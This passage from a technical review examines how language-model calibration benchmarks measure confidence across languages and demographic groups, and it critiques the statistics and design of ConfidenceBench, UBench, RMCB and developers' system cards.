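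How the questions were translated affects these results. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on questions translated by people, but only 0.6 points lower on those Du and colleagues translated with a language model. The two sets covered partly different tasks and languages, so Du and colleagues also compared human and machine translations of the same questions. Models scored higher on the machine version in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. For Tamil reading comprehension, the gap to English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with machine translations. The machine translations may stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for the models. Mistakes by human translators could also contribute, because a mistranslated question may no longer match its answer key. Either way, a benchmark that relies on machine translation may miss much of the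 problem.

General-purpose models also show large differences between languages, but not always in the same direction. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of small open models on human translations of MMLU. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages. For Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages, the figures were 12.1% and 13.7%. Olmo3 was slightly worse calibrated in English than in the other languages. LLaMA3 was underconfident outside English, unlike the decision models, while Aya was overconfident in every language. A comparison of languages should therefore report the confidence gap as well as the ECE.

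Wording can mislead users, as numbers can. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o expressed strong certainty, its answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Lower accuracy in Mandarin could produce this difference even if the model chose its words the same way in both languages, but users who trust the strong wording are still misled more often in Mandarin.

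### Measurements by the people a question is about

Researchers can test whether irrelevant details about a person affect calibration by changing one detail and leaving the rest of the question alone. Testoni and Calixto (2026) did this in *Calibrated?* with nine models and 2,364 questions from American medical licensing exams, adding one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. The table shows the average change from the original questions, in percentage points.

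| Added sentence | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient identifies as heterosexual" | −1.2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| "The patient identifies as homosexual" | −2.7 | −2.2 | +0.5 |

The sentence about a heterosexual patient is an important control because it shows that any extra sentence can lower accuracy a little. The further loss in accuracy for homosexual patients is evidence of unequal treatment, though an attribute can be statistically associated with some diseases. In one open-ended case, GPT-5.1 changed a correct explanation of kidney failure to one involving HIV, which nothing in the case supported.

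Testoni and Calixto overstate their results by calling them a "calibration crisis", because on average confidence fell almost as much as accuracy. The clearest exception was GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell by 3.1 points and confidence by only 0.1. Their main evidence is the Brier score, which rose by 29%, or about 0.02, for Llama-3.1-70B when the patient was homosexual. But the model's accuracy also fell from 84.3% to 81.4%, which on its own raises the score's uncertainty term by 0.019.

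Their confidence values are also calculated from the entropy of ten sampled answers, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, so they are not probabilities of being correct. If seven answers agree and the other three all choose the same alternative, the confidence is 0.56, not 0.7. The results are therefore better evidence of how the models' certainty changed than of how well calibrated the models were.

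Other studies of groups of people measure something different from calibration to the truth. *The Confidence Trap* (Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma, 2026) compares models' probabilities for "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations with human judgments of which version is more biased, so a low error means that a model's confidence matches human stereotypes. Its summary measure, Gender-ECE, averages the errors for male and female pronouns, which hides the difference between them. On one dataset, Falcon3-7B scored 0.149, the average of 0.081 for male pronouns and 0.217 for female ones.

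In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models answered questions while playing people of different races, genders and ages. Some models' confidence varied with the role, although their answers hardly changed. This may reveal stereotypes about how confident such people are, but it does not show how well calibrated the models are when people from those groups use them.

### False signs of unfairness

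Groups with fewer questions look worse calibrated even if the model is equally well calibrated on every group. With ten bins and evenly spread confidence, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.10 on a group of 100 questions and 0.03 on a group of 1,000. The easiest remedy is to use the same number of questions for each group and apply the corrections for chance described earlier.

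Unequal label noise has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers questions in two languages with a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time in both. If 2% of the answer keys are wrong in the first language and 12% in the second, and wrong answers never match a wrong key, the measured accuracies are about 88% and 79%. The model then looks overconfident by about 2 points in the first language and 11 in the second.

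Such differences are realistic. In the audit of MMLU described earlier, a third of the virology questions had a wrong key, far more than in most subjects. Parallel translations share their answer keys, so errors in the original affect all languages, but translation adds new errors. In Grimbly's study of African languages, the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof questions had been translated from English through French, so errors could enter at either step. Auditors should check a random sample from every group and correct each group's results using that group's own error rates. The correction will be rough, because an audit of 200 questions that finds 12% wrong keys has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

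Differences in difficulty are harder to interpret. Suppose that in every subject a model is overconfident by 10 points on hard questions and underconfident by 5 on easy ones, which is the usual hard-easy effect. It will look underconfident by 2 points in a subject with 80% easy questions and overconfident by 7 in one with 20%. For questions of the same difficulty, the model's calibration is the same in both subjects, but people who ask about the harder subject still get overconfident answers. A benchmark should therefore report both the raw gap between confidence and accuracy, which describes what users experience, and a gap adjusted for difficulty, which helps to explain it.

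The adjusted gap depends on how testers define difficulty. The difference in AUROC between English and the African languages almost disappeared when Grimbly matched accuracy. Most of it remained when he instead matched the difficulty of each question in English, measured by the error rate of up to 5,226 other models. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at almost every difficulty level, so the questions may simply have been harder for them in those languages. He recommends reporting an adjusted gap next to the raw one and stating which questions and difficulty score it uses.

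### How many questions each group needs

To compare the confidence gaps of two groups, a tester can estimate the number of questions needed in each group with

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × A(1 − A) / d²

Here A is the accuracy, d is the difference to detect, and the constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 80% accuracy, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,000 questions per group. A 10-point difference takes about 250, and a 2-point difference about 6,300. Parallel translations reduce the number of questions needed because the same questions tend to be hard in both languages. If results in the two languages have a correlation of 0.5, about 500 translated pairs are enough to detect a 5-point difference.

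These figures are for one comparison planned in advance. If a tester checks 20 groups separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the checks are independent. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the overall risk at or below 5%, but it raises the requirement from 1,000 questions per group to about 1,900. It is better to name a few important groups beforehand and treat differences found in any other group as suggestions for a new test.

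Searching for the worst group creates the same problem. If a model has no true confidence gap in any of 20 groups, with 200 questions each and 80% accuracy, the largest measured gap will typically be about six points.

The same effect explains why Dai and colleagues measured a positive error even for the exact probabilities in ProbabilityBench. They divided the peer-review cases into 53 groups and the credit-risk cases into 45, in addition to the group of all cases. Some groups depended on relevant facts, such as the type of paper, and others on irrelevant ones, such as the month of submission. With ten confidence bins, they calculated

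multicalibration error = largest value, over all groups and bins, of |sum of (outcome − confidence) in that group and bin| / number of all cases

Taking the largest absolute value picks out chance deviations, but the estimates moved toward the true values as the samples grew. The measure also detected a real failure in predictions that give every case the overall acceptance or default rate. These predictions are perfectly calibrated for all cases together, but their multicalibration error was much larger than that of a simple statistical model.

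Testers can allow for chance with the same kind of simulation as for the ECE, recording the largest error across these groups and bins in each round. The simulation does not correct the formula's bias toward large groups. Because the formula divides by the total number of cases, a 20-point gap in a cell with 2% of the cases contributes only 0.004.

When some groups have few questions, hierarchical models can make the estimates more stable by moving each group's result toward the average of all groups. In a simple version,

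estimated gap = w × gap in the group + (1 − w) × average gap

with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n). Here τ is the typical size of real differences between groups, σ is the standard deviation of a single result, and n is the number of questions. Suppose τ is 3 points, σ is 40 and the average gap is 4. A group with a measured gap of 12 gets an estimate of 6.9 if it has 100 questions and 10.8 if it has 1,000.

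Moving each group's result toward an average reduces false alarms but can hide a real problem in a small group, so a report should also include the raw gap and its margin of error. The choice of which results to pool matters too. In Du and colleagues' study, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Moving the Qwen results toward the average of all models would have hidden part of that loss.

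### Equal calibration is not equal service

A model can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still be much less accurate for one of them. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3 was better calibrated in Yoruba than in French, with an ECE of 8.2% compared with 13.9%. But it answered only 27.4% of the four-option questions correctly in Yoruba, barely more than random guessing would achieve, compared with 51.3% in French.

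Recalibration doesn't solve this. Grimbly found that a model could answer 7.6% of African-language questions, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. Recalibrating each language lowered the ECE but left this share unchanged, because the order of the answers stayed the same. Similarly, Du and colleagues found that 500 labeled questions per language were enough to set a new threshold that gave about 95% accuracy, but the models could then answer 85% of the English questions and only 60% of the Tamil ones.

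Some standards of fairness even conflict with calibration. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied the dispute over a program that estimated whether American defendants would be arrested again. Critics objected that its errors affected Black and white defendants differently, and defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both. The paper considers three conditions:

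- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have it also get the same average score in each group.

It proves that all three can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups.

In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. However, the forecaster gave sunny days an 80% chance of rain in the rainy city and only a 20% chance in the dry one. The mayor of the rainy city could complain that this was unfair to her sunny days, although nobody could have identified them in advance.

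For question answering, the outcome is a correct answer. Suppose a calibrated model has 95% confidence in half of its English answers and 65% in the other half. In Swahili, it has 75% confidence in half of its answers and 45% in the other half. Correct answers then have an average confidence of 83% in English and 64% in Swahili. Raising the Swahili confidence to remove this difference would make the Swahili answers overconfident.

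*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated system can sometimes equalize one type of error between groups, but only by withholding information. It replaces the individual estimates for randomly chosen members of the group with better predictions with that group's average. This would fail in the language example, because even if every English answer had a confidence of 0.80, the average for correct English answers would still be far above 64%. Making one group's confidence less informative is also a poor way to help another. It is more sensible for a benchmark to require calibration in every group and to report accuracy and the share of questions a model can safely answer separately. Gaps between groups in those two measures can then be closed only by improving the model.

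A model can also be calibrated within groups and still discriminate directly. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested how models rank emergency patients by urgency. For DeepSeek-V3.1, hospital admission rates for women and men at the same urgency level differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, well within the 3-point limit the researchers had set in advance. But when they changed only the patient's sex, the resulting changes in urgency were uneven between women and men, by a ratio of 2.15 to 1. Testing calibration within groups would have missed this, so a benchmark that covers questions about people also needs pairs of cases that differ in only one attribute.

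### Combining groups into one score

A benchmark that publishes one calibration figure for all groups has to decide how much each group counts. Suppose 90% of users write in English, 8% in Spanish and 2% in Tamil, and two models have the following calibration errors, in percentage points and already corrected for chance:

| | English | Spanish | Tamil | Weighted by usage | Equal weights | Worst group |
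|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 6 | 15 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 15 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6 |

Model A is better for the average user, and model B is better by the other two measures. Usage weights suit a company that wants to know how often its present users will be misled. But if a model works badly in Tamil, few people may use it in Tamil, so these weights can make the failure look unimportant. Equal weights avoid this, but the result then depends on how finely the benchmark divides its groups. If it splits Spanish into five regional varieties, Spanish counts five times as much as a language that isn't split.

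The worst-group error is the best check on whether a model is safe to offer to everyone, but it is also the most sensitive to chance and to wrong answer keys. Testers should report it with a simulated reference and, ideally, retest the worst group on new questions. For all three summaries, they should calculate the error within each group before averaging. If they average signed confidence gaps instead, overconfidence in one language will cancel underconfidence in another.

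The choice of languages affects rankings. Du and colleagues compared their results in 14 languages with an English-only leaderboard. The model ranked 17th on the leaderboard had the best accuracy and the lowest ECE in their test, and its overconfidence hardly increased outside English. The leaderboard's top model came second in their test, but its overconfidence grew by 2.4 points outside English. Some of the changes in rank come from differences between the two tests' tasks, but an English-only test could not have detected the growth in overconfidence.

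## How existing calibration benchmarks measure up

Researchers have built several benchmarks to test confidence. Each meets only some of the requirements above, and some have the same faults as the accuracy benchmarks they borrow from.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench in July 2026. It has 200 private four-option questions, 50 in each of four categories:

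- **Spatial reasoning**, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
- **High-precision mathematics**, in which a single rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- **Word lookup**, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel.
- **Unknowable questions**, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

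Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models scored worse than the benchmark's random-guessing reference of 0.1875. That reference is unfair to models of moderate accuracy, so the table compares the scores of the two leaders and those five models with the score each would get if its confidence always equaled its overall accuracy.

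| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of the constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
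| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

By this measure, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearly worse than a constant. The top models are also no longer tied, because more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from accuracy.

**Refusals.** The benchmark counts a refusal or an unreadable reply as a random answer with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues reason that leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are. But most refusals were on word-lookup questions, and most of those were about copyright, not uncertainty. The rule therefore scores these models as if they had expressed well-calibrated uncertainty. Refusing improves the score of a model that would have stated 90% confidence on such questions and been right 40% of the time, since its answers would have scored 0.49.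 It worsens the score of a model that knew the words.

It is also unclear whether the published scores follow the rule, because the results table counts only non-refusals. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time and scored 0.133. If that score excludes refusals, applying the rule would raise it to 0.143.

**The human tester.** One volunteer answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each, and got a Brier score of 0.105. The difference of 0.002 from the best models is too small to be meaningful, since the standard error on 200 questions is roughly 0.01. The volunteer's published accuracies are also inconsistent. The four categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, but the paper gives an overall accuracy of 70.5%.

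A benchmark that compares models with many people is more informative. *GRACE* (2025) used a tournament in which human teams saw clues one at a time and chose when to answer. On most questions, people who had the right answer were more than 50% likely to commit to it, while models were less than 45% likely to do so. The models were also more confident in their wrong answers than people were in theirs.

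In a category of 50 questions, an accuracy of 56% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The error bars in ConfidenceBench don't include this uncertainty, because they measure only the spread between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.5% with a spread of zero, although the standard error from having only 200 questions is about three points.

Models usually stated 25% confidence on questions in the unknowable category but were right far more often than that, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues describe as underconfidence. If that result is not due to chance, the options must contain clues, and the questions are not unknowable. The prompt may also encourage the low figure, since it defines 25 as a random guess.

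### UBench

UBench is much larger, with 11,978 items, but none of its questions are new. For *UBENCH*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 500 questions at random from each of 24 public datasets, including MMLU and GSM8K. The model receives one candidate answer to each question, which may be right or wrong, instead of producing its own. It chooses one of ten intervals, from 0–10% to 90–100%, for the probability that this answer is correct, and the midpoint of the interval becomes its confidence.

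Every model judges the same candidate answers, so differences in accuracy don't complicate the comparison, and a Brier score would be directly comparable between models. But we can learn little from the results about a model's confidence in its own answers, which tends to be higher.

Wang and colleagues ranked 20 models by the average of four measures rather than by the Brier score: the ECE, the largest gap in any interval, the plain average of the gaps, and the same average for intervals above 50%. The last three ignore how many answers an interval contains. On SingleEq, a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.053, lower than on 17 of the other datasets. Its largest gap was 0.85, in an interval that can't have held more than 31 of the 500 answers. Yet GPT-4o's average of the four measures was worse on SingleEq than on any other dataset.

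The midpoints cause a smaller error. A model that put every right answer in the top interval and every wrong one in the bottom interval would get an ECE of 0.05, because the highest confidence it can express is 95% and the lowest is 5%. Results also depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues removed the instructions to play a role and think step by step, the ECE of GLM4-flash rose from 0.17 to 0.30.

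GPT-4 wrote the wrong options for datasets that had none. Two people checked each item, and a third joined them if they disagreed. They approved all but 22 of the 12,000 items (99.82%). Judging by the published share of each dataset, all 22 came from Cosmos QA, a reading-comprehension set, so the reviewers apparently removed none of the 500 MMLU items. By the estimate of Gema and colleagues, about 32 of those 500 would contain an error. The review was probably better at catching flawed wrong options than incorrect answer keys.

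### A benchmark for confidence estimators

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests confidence estimators, which are separate programs that examine a model's written reasoning or internal activity and predict whether its final answer is right. Its Reasoning Model Confidence estimation Benchmark (RMCB), presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, contains 347,496 reasoning texts from six open models. The estimators learn from 10,000 questions and are tested on about 52,000 from other datasets in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning.

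An estimator that reads the whole text had the best AUROC, 0.672, and an ECE of 0.160. A variant that also uses the reasoning steps had the best ECE, 0.148, and an AUROC of 0.670. Because the variant's AUROC was only 0.002 lower, these two results hardly support the persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration that Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe. No estimator was very good. The best Brier score was 0.208, and a constant confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25.

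The models' stated confidence was the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.279. That comparison is uneven because the estimators were trained on thousands of graded answers, while the stated confidence had no such correction. Recalibration alone can remove most of a model's ECE, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues excluded about 6.5% of the outputs, mainly because they were empty or repeated themselves endlessly. This removed 14.5% of the test answers from the smallest model, Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, but only 2.2% of those from QwQ-32B. The two models were therefore tested on different questions, and Phi's were probably easier. The researchers also limited replies to 4,096 tokens, which Müller and colleagues had found too low for some reasoning models.

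### The benchmarks side by side

The table compares these three benchmarks and three from earlier sections with the main requirements. "Not reported" means the benchmark's paper does not give the information.

| Requirement | ConfidenceBench | UBench | RMCB | Humanity's Last Exam | KalshiBench | ProbabilityBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | One author wrote all 200 questions | Random 500 from each of 24 public datasets | Six public test sets | Contributed questions that models failed | Random 300 from markets closing after October 1, 2025 | Random simulated cases |
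| Difficulty levels | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | None; the filter removed easier questions | Not reported | Three, set by hiding facts |
| Format | Four options, stated confidence | Rating of a supplied answer in ten intervals | Options and open answers, mostly trained estimators | Options and short answers, stated confidence | Yes/no, stated probability | Yes/no, reported probability |
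| Checked keys | Computation and primary sources; no outside audit reported | Two reviewers, a third for disputes | Not reported | Expert review; later audits found many errors | Official market outcomes | Exact by design |
| Grading | Option letter | Chosen interval | Text matching; GPT-5-nano for open answers | Model judge | Match with the outcome | Comparison with the exact probability |
| Main scores | Brier score, signed gap, ECE | ECE and three other gap measures | AUROC, ECE, Brier score | Accuracy, RMS calibration error | Accuracy, Brier score, skill, ECE | KL divergence |
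| Intervals | Spread over three runs | None in the model ranking | Spread over models | Not reported for calibration error | Not reported | Spread over three repetitions |
| Group labels | Four categories of 50 | Four abilities, 24 datasets | Five fields | Dozens of subjects | 13 categories of 1 to 83 | 53 and 45 groups |
| Protection from memorization | Private questions | Not reported; sources are public | Not reported; sources are public | Private set besides the public one | Events after the stated training cutoffs | New cases on demand |

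The row for intervals is the weakest. None of the six reports its main calibration results with an interval that accounts for the limited number of questions, although the existing data would be enough to calculate one for each. The group labels are also less useful than they look. Nel suggests that calibration worsens in fields such as cryptocurrency and science, but the sample has only 11 questions on cryptocurrency and one on science. None of the six compares calibration across languages, or between paired cases that differ only in a detail about a person.

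The meaning of a score can also be unclear. *Humanity's Last Exam* treats high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that a model that is always right but states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100% without hallucinating.

### Better benchmarks or wider reporting

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue that the main obstacle is getting calibration metrics adopted. The metrics need only a confidence and a correctness judgment for each answer, and the two researchers write that most benchmarks already provide both. They propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that paper reviewers treat a missing score as a flaw in the method. They exclude open-ended writing, for which researchers have not agreed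 how to define either confidence or correctness.

The case for adding calibration to existing benchmarks is strong in several respects. Adding a line to the prompt and a column to the results table takes little work. It would also cover the tasks people use models for, while ConfidenceBench covers four unusual kinds of question. Researchers rely on models' confidence when they use models as judges or to select training data, usually without checking it. A purpose-built benchmark can also have the same faults as older ones. UBench and RMCB, for example, reuse public questions and their answer keys.

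Benchmarks provide only one of the two inputs, the answer key, despite the claim that they already provide both. The confidence depends on how the tester asks for it, and the choice of method can reverse a ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense acknowledge that stated confidence is sensitive to the prompt and that ECE estimates are biased. A "calibration" column would mean little unless every developer used the same method to fill it in.

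Developers can fix faults in the analysis through better reporting, without writing new questions. They can add a Brier score, uncertainty intervals, trivial baselines, results for several prompts, the number of refusals and separate results for groups that the benchmark already labels.

But reporting cannot undo a filter that kept only the questions models failed, correct a wrong answer key, remove a memorized question from a model's training data or add a language that the benchmark leaves out. More reporting could even do harm. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that training optimizes what people measure. Suppose developers measure calibration on MMLU, where an estimated 6.49% of questions are faulty, and the test rejects right answers to all of those questions. A calibrated model with 95% confidence would then score only 88.8%. Developers who trained it to close the six-point gap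 would make it underconfident.

Errors in the answer keys are easier to fix later if developers publish the model's confidence and answer for each question. Others can then recalculate the scores with corrected keys without running the models again, which they can't do from an average calibration error alone.

Calibration should be reported more widely without waiting for a better benchmark, especially on tasks whose answers can be checked exactly. New question sets are needed mainly to fix faults in the data. They should represent real use, include enough questions for each group and stay out of the training data. Most of the six benchmarks in the table meet at most one of these three requirements.

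### What developers publish

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Their finding agrees with the earlier review by Hu and colleagues. In September 2026, developers still gave calibration little prominence in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model.

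Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on honesty and hallucinations, but its table of contents has no heading for calibration. According to its summary, on factual questions without sources to consult, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error. If the net score is correct minus incorrect answers, as in AA-Omniscience, the additional answers were wrong slightly more often than right. These results are useful for understanding when the model chooses to answer, but they don't measure its calibration.

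OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main points about safety, none of which concerns the calibration of stated confidence. Some of its tests would also be poorly suited to measuring calibration. OpenAI built its main set of difficult safety conversations around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A calibration error measured on this set would have the same selection problem as Humanity's Last Exam. The card does give 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests, on attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, which shows that developers can publish them.

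These protocols don't let readers compare calibration between the two companies' models. OpenAI warns that even its own safety scores generally can't be compared with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. That can work for accuracy on a fixed test, but a calibration figure also depends on the prompt, the source of confidence and the treatment of refusals.

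Outside leaderboards currently offer a better comparison because they can test all models in the same way. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs and its partners ask every model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, although this doesn't remove the exam's faults. Developers could add to this with little effort by publishing their prompt and, for each question in a public benchmark, the model's answer, confidence and grade.
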